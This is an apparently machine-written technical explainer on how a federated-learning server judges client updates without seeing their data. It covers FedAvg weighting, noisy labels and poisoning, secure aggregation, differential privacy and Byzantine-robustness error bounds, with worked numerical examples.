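# Judging clients in federated learning without seeing their data

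## How federated learning works and what the server has to judge

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. A central server sends the model to these holders, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only its change to the model, called an update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, where the useful data are photographs and typed text, including passwords, that few people would want to upload.

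By 2019 Google was using federated learning for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it for its own keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey that grew out of a workshop at Google. The survey separates two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, possibly billions of them, and each will probably take part only once in training a given model. In the cross-silo setting, there are typically between 2 and 100 clients, such as hospitals that want a better diagnostic model or banks that want to detect fraud, and the same clients return round after round. A server can therefore judge a hospital by its record over many rounds, but it may have only one update by which to judge a phone.

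In both settings the server never sees the data. If half the labels are wrong, the server's operator has to infer that from what the clients send, whereas an engineer who trains a model on a company's own files can open them and check.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, commonly 500 to 10,000 of them when the clients are phones. A round goes as follows.

1. The server picks some clients. With phones it picks perhaps 50 to 5,000, from those that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
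2. The server sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), written $w_t$ for round $t$.
3. Each client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. Each client returns that version, or equivalently its update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and reports how many examples it used.
5. The server averages what came back, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

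The averaging rule of McMahan and colleagues is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. With $S_t$ for the set of clients in the round, it is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

A client with 600 examples counts three times as much as a client with 200. The server weights clients this way because, if each client takes one training step on all its data, the weighted average equals the step the server would have taken on the pooled data. In practice, clients take many steps before they report, so the two are only approximately equal.

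The formula uses $n_k$ as each client reports it. In Flower, a software framework for federated learning, *FedAvg* by default weights each update by the "num-examples" field in the client's reply. A client that overstates this number gains influence over the model, and the averaging does not correct for it. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

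### Loss, gradient, norm and cosine similarity

Nearly every method of judging clients rests on four quantities.

The *loss* measures how badly a model's predictions miss the labels in the data. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the supplied label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The *gradient* lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The *norm* of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The *cosine similarity* of two updates compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their norms, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite).

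In a model with only two parameters, client A might send the update (3, 4), which has norm 5. Client B sends (6, 8), which points in the same direction but is twice as long, so it has norm 10 and a cosine similarity of 1 to A's update. Client C sends (4, −3), which also has norm 5 but a similarity of 0 to A's update. A client that sent (−3, −4) would have a similarity of −1 and would cancel A's update if the two had equal weight.

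Now suppose that only A and C take part, and that A reports 100 examples and C reports 300. FedAvg moves the model by (3.75, −1.25). If A had claimed 900 examples, FedAvg would have moved the model by (3.25, 2.25), increasing the second parameter instead of decreasing it.

### What can be wrong with a client

Annotation costs money and clients have little reason to spend it, so *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) calls clean labels at every client nearly impossible to ensure. Wrong labels are only one thing people mean by a bad client, and they come in two kinds that do quite different damage.

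Random label errors are spread across the wrong classes. If a client with ten classes mislabels 60 percent of its images at random, 40 percent of its cat images are still labeled "cat" and each of the nine wrong labels gets under 7 percent. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (Scott, Luo and Ho, 2026) points out that the true class can therefore remain the strongest signal under heavy corruption. Consistent errors give many images the same wrong label. If the same 60 percent of cat images are all labeled "dog", a model that learns from this client alone will learn that cats are dogs. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) compared such patterns in simulations on two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The most harmful pattern gave each affected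 class the label of the next one, and training failed when seven of the ten classes were shifted this way.

Data quality also depends on the task. Sharp, well-labelled street photographs don't help train a model for reading X-rays. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to screen for relevance before training starts. The server uses a cryptographic protocol to measure how far a client's set of labels overlaps with the labels the task needs, and keeps only clients whose overlap is above a threshold.

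A client may also have too little data. Tsai and colleagues found that clients with datasets below a certain size could not support effective learning at all. How thinly a client spreads its examples across classes matters too. In one test, every client had 500 CIFAR-10 images, and models from clients with more classes generally did better, except for a dip at around eight classes. The dip went away when each client had 1,000 images.

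Faulty equipment corrupts the inputs but not the labels. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists examples such as low-resolution camera pictures enlarged by software, and bugs in data preparation that invert an image's pixels or run words together. In a data centre, someone would find such a bug with ordinary analysis tools, but a federated server cannot detect it directly. Scott and colleagues found that noisy images and wrong labels affect a model's outputs differently, so one test does not detect every fault.

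Some clients, called free-riders, contribute little or nothing and still receive the finished model. They are a particular worry when the clients are business competitors.

A client's update may also be corrupted deliberately. An attacker can alter the examples a client trains on, which is called data poisoning, or the update itself, which is called update poisoning. Poisoned data reaches the server only through the update it produces, so data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning. It is probably a weaker attack, though the 2019 survey reports no known formal proof that it is weaker. Theorists usually assume the worst case, a Byzantine client, which can send the server anything.

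A backdoor, a fault that shows only on chosen inputs, is the hardest kind of poisoning to notice. A model with a backdoor might classify green cars as birds and get everything else right. Its overall accuracy looks normal, and according to the survey, even accuracy measured client by client may not reveal the backdoor.

### The honest client with unusual data

A specialist eye hospital in a federation of general clinics might have mostly scans of a disease that the clinics see twice a year. The shared model does badly on those scans, and the hospital's update points away from everyone else's. A client with bad labels can look the same in both respects, but the hospital may be the only client from which the model can learn the disease. A client can also have both an unusual mix of diseases and bad labels. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), a study of retinal scans, assumes that clinical sites can differ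 both in their mix of diseases and in how reliably they label their scans.

Honest differences between clients go by the name of heterogeneity, or non-IID data (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", which is what such data are not). They take several forms:

- The mix of labels differs. Kangaroos turn up in Australia and in zoos.
- The inputs differ. People write the same words with different slants and stroke widths.
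- One label covers different-looking things. A parked car in winter is under snow in some places only.
- One input gets different labels. The likeliest next word in a message varies by person and region.
- The amounts differ, sometimes enormously.

The fourth form is the difficult one to judge, because when two clients label the same input differently, an outsider can't tell whether one of them is wrong. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, add differences that depend on when and where a client collected its data.

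Whether the server should exclude a client can depend on whether the client's data lacks some classes or is mislabelled. Tsai and colleagues ran one experiment in which 90 percent of clients had balanced data and the rest had only two, four or seven of the ten classes. Excluding the clients with missing classes lowered the final accuracy, although including them made training take more rounds. In a second experiment, 80 percent of the clients had mislabelled data, and excluding those clients raised accuracy. The server also tested each client's model on images held by the server. The score generally fell as a client's classes became fewer, and it fell as the labels got worse. Tsai and colleagues concede that the server cannot tell from the score which of the two caused the fall.

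Asking the clients is not much help because they may not know how their data compare with other clients' data, may regard the answer as private, or may lie to be selected. *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity* (2026) presents a method that relies on quality reports from clients and acknowledges that malicious clients could falsify them to gain influence.

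### How experiments simulate heterogeneity

Most researchers don't have access to real clients, such as phones or hospitals, so they divide a public dataset among simulated ones. How they divide it determines how much the clients differ. In 2016 McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit and divided it so that most of their 100 clients had only two digits. With one set of training options, their larger network then needed 350 rounds to reach 99 percent accuracy, compared with 34 when they shuffled the data first.

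Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, turned this all-or-nothing split into a dial. They drew each client's label mix $q$ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to one:

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p).$$

Here $p$ is the overall mix of classes and $\alpha$ controls how closely each client's mix matches it. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, every client's mix approaches $p$, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client's data comes from a single class. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients of 500 images each, plain FedAvg lost most of its accuracy when $\alpha$ was very small. In 2025, Jimenez and colleagues tested FedAvg and newer methods on six datasets and likewise found that performance fell sharply mainly when the differences between clients were extreme.

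Many later papers drop $p$ and give every class the same parameter $\alpha$. With ten equally common classes, the chance that two random draws from one client's label mix give the same class is then $(\alpha+1)/(10\alpha+1)$. This is 10.1 percent at $\alpha = 100$, 18 percent at 1, 25 percent at 0.5 and 55 percent at 0.1, compared with 10 percent if all clients had the same label mix. The adjectives papers use for these settings do not match the figures very closely. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls 0.5 severe, while *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reserves "extreme" for values of 0.1 and below.

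The same $\alpha$ can also mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply it by $p$, which is one tenth for each CIFAR-10 class, so their $\alpha = 1$ is the other papers' 0.1. *Dynamic Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a third convention, which splits each class in turn among the clients, so their datasets differ in size as well as content. A claim that some defence "works at $\alpha = 0.1$" is hard to interpret without knowing which convention it uses.

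In its usual form, the Dirichlet split varies only the mix of labels between clients. It doesn't reproduce differences such as snow-covered cars or regional vocabulary, and *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) points to datasets with natural divisions between clients as the more realistic test. But the split does let the experimenter know exactly which clients are corrupt. Every simulated client starts out honest, and the experimenter corrupts a chosen few, as the retinal study did, then checks which ones a method caught.

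### The question for the server's operator

A real server cannot observe the quality of a client's data or the client's honesty, so it has to use proxy scores, numbers that stand in for them. Most of the methods that Soltani and colleagues catalogue draw on one or more of three sources of evidence. Loss scores measure how badly a model predicts a client's own examples. Agreement scores measure how close a client's update is, in distance or direction, to other clients' updates or their average. Trusted-data scores measure how a client's model or update fares against a dataset that the server holds and believes to be clean.

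All three can give the specialist eye hospital a poor score. The model may never learn the disease if the operator discards the hospital's update, but accepting every odd update would also let in the mislabelled and poisoned ones. For each client with a poor score, the operator must therefore decide, without seeing the client's data, whether the data are wrong for the task or merely unlike the data behind the comparison, and how much the update should count.

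## Establishing what the server can and cannot observe

Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, listed six jobs that engineers ordinarily do by looking at the data: checking a few random examples before training, examining the examples a model gets wrong, looking up unfamiliar words or classes, finding out why a model does badly for some users, labeling examples by hand, and searching for groups that the training data leave out. The operator of a federated server cannot do any of these directly. The operator may not even know whether the data are in the right format, according to *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a post by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and the US standards agency NIST. The unit, which interviewed winners of a joint competition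 in privacy technology, warns that a malicious client often looks no different from an honest one with poor data. The competition avoided the problem by giving every participant clean, evenly distributed data in an agreed format.

### What the server receives

The server can observe a few things directly, such as when a reply arrives. It relies solely on what the client reports for most other information.

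| What the server may receive | Can the client misstate it? | What the server can check |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Yes, it can send any numbers | Format, norm and likeness to other updates, but not which data produced it |
| Number of examples | Yes | Whether it fits the client's other figures |
| Loss on the client's own data | Yes | Very little, since recomputing it takes the data |
| Summary of the data, such as averages | Yes | Whether it fits the client's other figures |
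| Participation record | Only the part that the device itself logs | Connections, replies and dropouts |

The update is the server's closest link to a client's data, but Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpectralKrum* that the server cannot verify where an update came from or whether it is correct. They built a filter that compares each update with the directions in which the model has already moved. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the filter had little advantage over simpler methods when clients trained on shifted labels, because the resulting updates were too similar to honest ones.

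A client may distort its update without intending sabotage. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) analyses a simple case in which every client sends one number and the server averages them. Suppose nine clients have the number 0, the tenth has 10, and each wants the average to be close to its own number. If everyone is honest, the average is 1. If the tenth client sends 20 instead, the average is 2, which is better for that client and worse for the other nine.

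FedAvg weights each client by the number of examples it reports, and *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) notes that the server has neither the authority nor an effective way to check that number. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round, and had one client claim three times its real number of examples. On CIFAR-10, the shared model's accuracy fell by 2.58 percentage points with FedAvg and by up to 3.79 points with three other training methods.

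Wu and colleagues propose that the server estimate the number instead. If a client goes through its data once in $R$ steps, with learning rate $\eta$ (the step size) and average gradient $\bar g_k$, then roughly

$$R \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}{\eta\, \lVert \bar g_k \rVert},$$

and multiplying $R$ by the number of examples per step gives the size of the dataset. The steps do not all point the same way, so the formula also needs a correction factor. The client supplies both this factor and the average gradient. The server compares the factor with values from its own trial runs, but it cannot see how the client arrived at the gradient. The method can therefore catch a client whose figures contradict one another, while a client with false but consistent figures might pass. Nor would a correct count reveal that a client holds ten copies of the same photograph.

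The server can also ask clients to test the shared model on their own examples and report the loss. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for Android phones, which could send out such tests as well as training jobs. The engineers received the results only as averages and similar summaries of a whole round. A server that receives an individual client's loss still cannot verify it.

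Some methods have clients send the server a summary of their data. In *TriGuard-FL*, each client sends the average and spread of the model's internal representations of its examples, with noise added. The client also computes its own trust score by comparing its summary with one the server sends out. A dishonest client could misreport both the summary and the score.

Participation records are more reliable because the server makes many of them itself. In Google's system, 6 to 10 percent of phones dropped out of each round on average, and the logs let engineers distinguish a failed upload from a crash at the start of training. But a phone with a perfect participation record may still have wrong labels. The phones also took part anonymously, so the server could not use these records to build a reputation for each one. Google used Android's attestation service, which helps to confirm that a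 phone and its app are genuine, but Bonawitz and colleagues left open what to do about people who use genuine phones to manipulate a model.

### Two datasets with the same update

Even a perfectly honest client can leave the server in the dark. Take a model with one parameter, $\theta$, which predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$ and has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$. Client A holds one example, $(x, y) = (1, 2)$. Client B holds two, $(1, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$. The gradient for one example is $x(\theta x - y)$, so the two clients' average gradients are

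$$g_A = \theta - 2, \qquad g_B = \tfrac12\big[(\theta - 3) + (\theta - 1)\big] = \theta - 2.$$

These are equal at every $\theta$. If both clients use the same settings and all their data at each step, their updates are always identical, so the server cannot use them to tell A from B. The clients do report different numbers of examples, but A would also report two if it held its example twice.

If B used its examples one at a time, its update would depend slightly on their order. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, two steps take A to 0.38 and B to either 0.37 or 0.39.

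The losses, on the other hand, are different:

$$L_A = \tfrac12(\theta - 2)^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac12(\theta - 2)^2 + \tfrac12.$$

At $\theta = 2$, A's loss is 0 and B's is 0.5. B's loss is 0.5 higher than A's at every $\theta$, so the two losses have the same gradient. A server that receives honest losses can tell the two clients apart, but it can't tell why they differ. Suppose $x = 1$ means one dose of a drug and $y$ is the number of days a patient took to recover. B's patients may have recovered after three days and one day, in which case B's records are correct and show that recovery times vary, which A's single record can't show. Or both may have recovered after two days, and a clerk mistyped both records. B's update and loss are the same in both cases. A's loss of 0 doesn't prove that its record is right either, since A's patient may have taken five days to recover and someone may have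 written down two.

Exact matches like this are rare in larger models. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, studied whether a company could pass off one training set as another by finding different data with the same gradient. They proved that in a fully connected classifier, the simplest kind of neural network, two different single examples never have the same gradient. For larger batches, infinitely many other batches may match if pixels can take any value, but they knew of no efficient way to find a match made up of valid images and labels.

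A match is also unlikely to arise by accident. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives a bound on the volume of data points whose gradient lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given gradient. Under mild conditions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a data point and $r$ is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. With $d - r = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $10^{-100}$, up to a constant factor.

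In a realistic network, clients with different data will almost certainly send different updates. But the server does not know what update a client would have sent if its labels had been right. Comparing clients' updates, which the next section discusses, only partly makes up for this.

### Why quality depends on the model's purpose

Guidance that the European Union (2025) published as *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended purpose. To put this as a formula, let $Q$ be the target distribution, meaning the mix of cases that the finished model will meet, and let $L_Q(w)$ be the average loss of a model $w$ on those cases. One way to define the quality of client $k$'s data is the amount by which they lower this loss:

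$$q_k = L_Q(w_{\text{without } k}) - L_Q(w_{\text{with } k}).$$

Take client A from the last example and add client C, which holds $(1, 4)$. Training on A alone gives $\theta = 2$, and training on both with equal weight gives $\theta = 3$. If the right answer in actual use is 2, adding C raises the loss from 0 to 0.5, so $q_C = -0.5$. If the right answer is 4, adding C lowers the loss from 2 to 0.5, so $q_C = 1.5$. C sends the server the same information whether the right answer is 2 or 4.

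The server often doesn't know $Q$. In 2019, Google wanted keyboard models that worked for its users in general, but it trained them only on phones with recent versions of Android and at least 2 GB of memory, and only while the phones were charging and on an unmetered network. In some countries, most people rarely have access to an unmetered network. Bonawitz and colleagues could not look at the data to see how much this mattered, so they relied on live trials of the finished models with users. They had not yet found it to be a problem. Hospitals that train a model together may likewise want to offer it to other hospitals, whose patients they have never seen.

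Judging clients by how closely their data matches the overall mix can penalize good clients with unusual data. One check in the European Union guidance is to ask clients for statistics about their data and place more confidence in those that resemble the rest. The specialist eye hospital described earlier would do badly on this check, however good its labels were. In the British post, Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool add that a server without the right answers is easy to mislead.

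### What updates can reveal

An operator could ask clients for more, such as a few sample records or the loss on each class. But clients chose federated learning to avoid sharing their data, and even an update may reveal some of it. *TIGER* (2026) explains that researchers who study this leakage distinguish two kinds of server. An honest-but-curious server follows the agreed procedure but tries to work out the clients' data from what it receives. A malicious server also alters the model so that the updates reveal more.

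For text, the risk is well established. *SOMP* (2026) reports tests in which clients trained GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. Even when clients went through their data 20 times before sending their updates, the reconstructed text scored 95.7 out of 100 for word overlap with the original.

Another client may be able to do the same, although it sees only the combined update. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (November 2026) recovered up to 80.2 percent of other clients' sentences word for word, from combined updates that covered too much text for earlier methods to recover even one sentence exactly. Their test data were film reviews, emails and medical papers. Recovery fell towards zero when the updates combined still more text. The full method works only on one family of language models. With short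 texts, every sentence it produced was genuine, but in the test with the longest texts, a third were not. These are simulations, but they show that combining updates is not enough to keep text private.

For images, by contrast, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) concluded that reconstruction is improbable in modern systems configured as organisations would actually use them, even if an update comes from a single image. Their paper, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested image classifiers and object detectors with an honest-but-curious server. It did not consider malicious servers, or attackers who already know what the clients' images tend to look like.

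Doubts about leakage can be enough to stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model, and the project went no further. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks. The European Union guidance also calls for a case-by-case analysis and warns against assuming that updates are anonymous.

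### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation addresses this risk by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. In a simplified version, the clients agree on random numbers, called masks, that add up to zero, and each client adds its mask to its update before sending it.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, first case | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Masks | 7 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
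| What the server receives | 9 | −1 | 7 | 15 |
| Updates, second case | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Masks | 4 | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| What the server receives | 9 | −1 | 7 | 15 |

In the first case one client is far from the other two, and in the second all three agree. The server receives the same three messages in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Google's protocol was more elaborate and took four exchanges of messages, partly so that the server could still get the sum when some phones dropped out.

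A server that receives only the sum of the clients' updates cannot compute the norm of one client's update, measure its cosine similarity to another, or test one client's model. It also may not see how many examples each client claims to have, because FedAvg needs only the total number.

The server's computation grew with the square of the number of phones, which in practice limited a group to a few hundred. For larger rounds, Google's system ran secure aggregation within separate groups, then added the group totals without secure aggregation. An operator might notice that one group's total was odd, but would not know which phone was responsible. A later section describes ways to score clients from sums like these.

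Google's server also held updates only in memory and stored nothing from a round until it had combined them, to protect the phones' owners from anyone who broke into the data centre. So even with secure aggregation switched off, an engineer who became suspicious a week later would have had no individual updates to examine.

### What differential privacy blurs

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one participant from a result. When the participant is a whole client, the guarantee is that, for any set $S$ of possible results,

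$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $M$ is the training procedure, and $D$ and $D'$ are the federation's data with and without one client. The inequality must hold in both directions, and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. To obtain the guarantee, Augenstein and colleagues shortened every update whose norm was above a fixed limit (clipping), then added random noise to the combined update.

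Clipping removes evidence about an update's length. With a length limit of 5, the updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (3, 4). If the clients clip their updates before sending them, the server cannot tell that one was originally twice as long as the other.

Noise hides small differences. Suppose one client's wrong labels would change a combined update from 15 to 16, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. If the two cases are equally likely, the best possible guess from one noisy result will be right 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If the same difference came up in 100 rounds with fresh noise each time, averaging the results would raise this to 89 percent. But every round also weakens the privacy guarantee, and a phone is unlikely to take part 100 times. Clients can instead add noise to their own updates, which protects them from the server but makes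 each update harder to judge.

The noise protects people. In one of the tests by Shrikanth and colleagues, the attacker recovered 100 of 128 sentences from updates without noise and none at any noise level they tried. Clipping the updates without adding noise made no difference.

Patterns that many clients share can survive the noise, and Augenstein and colleagues used this to find a software bug without looking at anyone's data. They simulated a keyboard app with text from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, and trained a model under differential privacy to generate words missing from the app's vocabulary. Normally the most likely words were programming terms such as "regex" and "xcode". When the researchers introduced a bug that joined the first two words of some sentences, "i have" and "i am" became the most likely. An engineer could guess from this that the app was failing to separate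 words, but couldn't tell which phones were affected.

### Phone fleets and hospitals under contract

When the clients are phones, the operator has little information beyond these signals. Google's engineers developed models on substitute data, such as Wikipedia text in place of typed messages. This helped them find faults in their own programs but not in the data on a given phone.

A handful of hospitals can sign a contract that gives an inspector access to the data on each hospital's premises, even if the server still receives only updates. An inspector who rereads 100 randomly chosen scans and finds no wrong label can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the hospital's labels are wrong. Staff at each site can also check that instruments and format conversions work properly and that every hospital prepares its data the same way, as the European Union guidance recommends.

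In *Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Tariq, Serhani and colleagues (2023) also ask whether a client really trained its model on its own data. An inspector can test this by repeating the training from the same starting point, if the hospital has kept the data and settings. The result will not match perfectly, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. But when Suliman and colleagues replaced a whole batch with other data, using the best methods then known for imitating its gradient, the mismatch was usually at least 10,000 times the largest rounding difference they had observed, though it was 100 times that difference in one less precise number format.

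An audit covers only the data the hospital held at the time, and experts may disagree about what a scan shows. If only two hospitals take part, as in the Swedish pilot, secure aggregation cannot hide their updates from each other, because each can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's.

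## Working out how far corruption can be told from honest difference

Suppose ten clients each send the server one number, and the server must compute the average over the honest clients. Three clients report 1 and seven report 0. The server is given that at most three of the ten are corrupted, but not which ones.

The three clients that reported 1 may be the corrupted ones, in which case the honest average is 0. Or three of the seven that reported 0 may be corrupted, which leaves three honest clients with 1 and four with 0, an average of 3/7, or about 0.43. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so it has to give the same answer. The best answer is 3/14, halfway between the two averages, which is off by 3/14 (about 0.21) in both cases. Any other answer is further off in one of the two cases. The plain average of the reports, 0.3, is off by 0.3 if the 1s are corrupted, and the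 median, 0, is off by 0.43 if they are honest.

The three could be specialist eye hospitals, or clinics with a faulty scanner. Asking them again doesn't help if they answer the same way each time, nor does more data at each client, because the problem isn't noise. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe the same dilemma for a client whose update looks "weird", and use it to derive a lower bound on the error of any training method, however long it runs. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, likewise separate the error that further training removes from the error that remains as long as some clients are Byzantine and the honest ones differ.

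The size of the remaining error depends on the number of corrupted clients and on how much honest clients can differ. If five of the ten clients may be corrupted, and five report 1 and five report 0, either group could be the honest one, and the server's error can be as large as 0.5. If only three may be corrupted, but three clients report a million and seven report 0, the error can be more than 214,000. The server can rule out such an error only if it has reason to believe that honest clients never differ that much. Every guarantee in this field therefore depends on an assumed limit on honest differences.

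### Measuring honest differences

The theory usually has each client send the gradient of its loss, which amounts to taking one training step per round. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, limit honest differences with a condition called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of honest clients, $L_k$ the loss of client $k$, and $L_{\mathcal{H}}$ the average loss over the honest clients. The condition is that, for every model $w$,

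$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla L_k(w) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side measures the spread of the honest gradients as the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. $G$ limits the spread that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how fast the spread can grow as the model moves away from that point and the average gradient gets larger.

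Most earlier work assumed that $B = 0$, which means one fixed number limits the spread for all model parameters. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a straight line. Take the previous section's model, which predicts $\theta x$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$. One honest client holds the example $(x,y) = (1,0)$ and another holds $(0,1)$. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, because a record with $x = 0$ carries no information about $\theta$. The average gradient is $\theta/2$ and the spread is $\theta^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed limit once $\theta$ is large enough. But the spread always equals the square of the average gradient, so the example satisfies the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

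### The breakdown point and the smallest possible error

Let $n$ now be the number of clients (not examples) and $f$ the number that are Byzantine. Let $\mu$ be the least curvature of the honest average loss, so a larger $\mu$ means a loss that rises more steeply around its minimum. Let $\varepsilon$ be the excess loss, the amount by which the final model's average loss over honest clients exceeds the lowest possible. Allouah and colleagues proved that a method can guarantee an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on every problem that meets the condition only if the Byzantine share $f/n$ is below $1/(2+B^2)$. Even then, $\varepsilon$ cannot be smaller than

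$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\big(n-2f-B^2 f\big)} .$$

The breakdown point is $1/(2+B^2)$. If the fraction of corrupt clients reaches or exceeds it, the error can be arbitrarily large. The breakdown point is one half when $B = 0$, the figure researchers had long assumed, and it falls as $B$ grows.

For 100 clients with $\mu = G = 1$, the smallest excess loss that any method can guarantee is as follows.

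| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | 10 Byzantine clients | 20 Byzantine clients | 30 Byzantine clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.018 | 0.063 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.021 | 0.125 | No guarantee |
| 3 | 20% | 0.025 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

In a one-parameter model with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - \theta^*)^2$, an excess loss of 0.125 means the parameter is off by 0.5. $B$ makes little difference with 10 Byzantine clients, but with 20, raising $B^2$ from 0 to 2 triples the unavoidable error, and at $B^2 = 3$ there is no guarantee.

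The proof is a more general version of the ten-client example. It divides the clients into three groups:

- $f$ clients have the loss $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, which is lowest at $z$.
- $f$ clients have the loss $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0.
- The other $n-2f$ clients have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2K}\theta^2$, which is also lowest at 0 but becomes flatter as $K$ grows.

In one scenario, the clients that favour $z$ are honest and the $f$ clients in the second group are Byzantine. In the other, the roles are reversed. The Byzantine clients behave exactly as honest clients with those losses would, so the server receives the same gradients in both scenarios, but the best model is different. Any model the server chooses is therefore some distance from the best one in at least one scenario.

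Setting $n = 10$, $f = 3$ and $\alpha$, $K$ and $z$ all to 1 gives the ten clients from before. If the clients that reported 1 are honest, the spread of the honest gradients is $\tfrac37 \cdot \tfrac47 = \tfrac{12}{49}$. Substituting this for $G^2$, with $B = 0$ and $\mu = 1$, gives a bound of $\tfrac{9}{392}$, or about 0.023. An error of $\tfrac{3}{14}$ in the parameter adds $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{3}{14}\right)^2$ to the loss, which exactly equals the bound.

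The breakdown point comes from the case in which the four middle clients have flat losses, so that their gradients are always 0. The best model is then $z$ if the first group is honest and 0 if the second group is, and with three clients in each group, there is no basis for choosing between them. The dissimilarity condition limits the damage. When the second group is honest, the seven honest gradients are $\alpha\theta$ three times and 0 four times. Their average is $\tfrac37\alpha\theta$, and their spread is $\tfrac43$ times the square of that average. The condition therefore allows flat losses only if $B^2$ is at least $\tfrac43$, or in general $(n-2f)/f$, which is equivalent to $f/n$ being at least $1/(2+B^2)$. In that case, $z$ can be arbitrarily far from 0, and the error can be arbitrarily large. If $B^2$ is smaller, the middle clients' losses must have some curvature, which limits how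 far apart the best models in the two scenarios can be.

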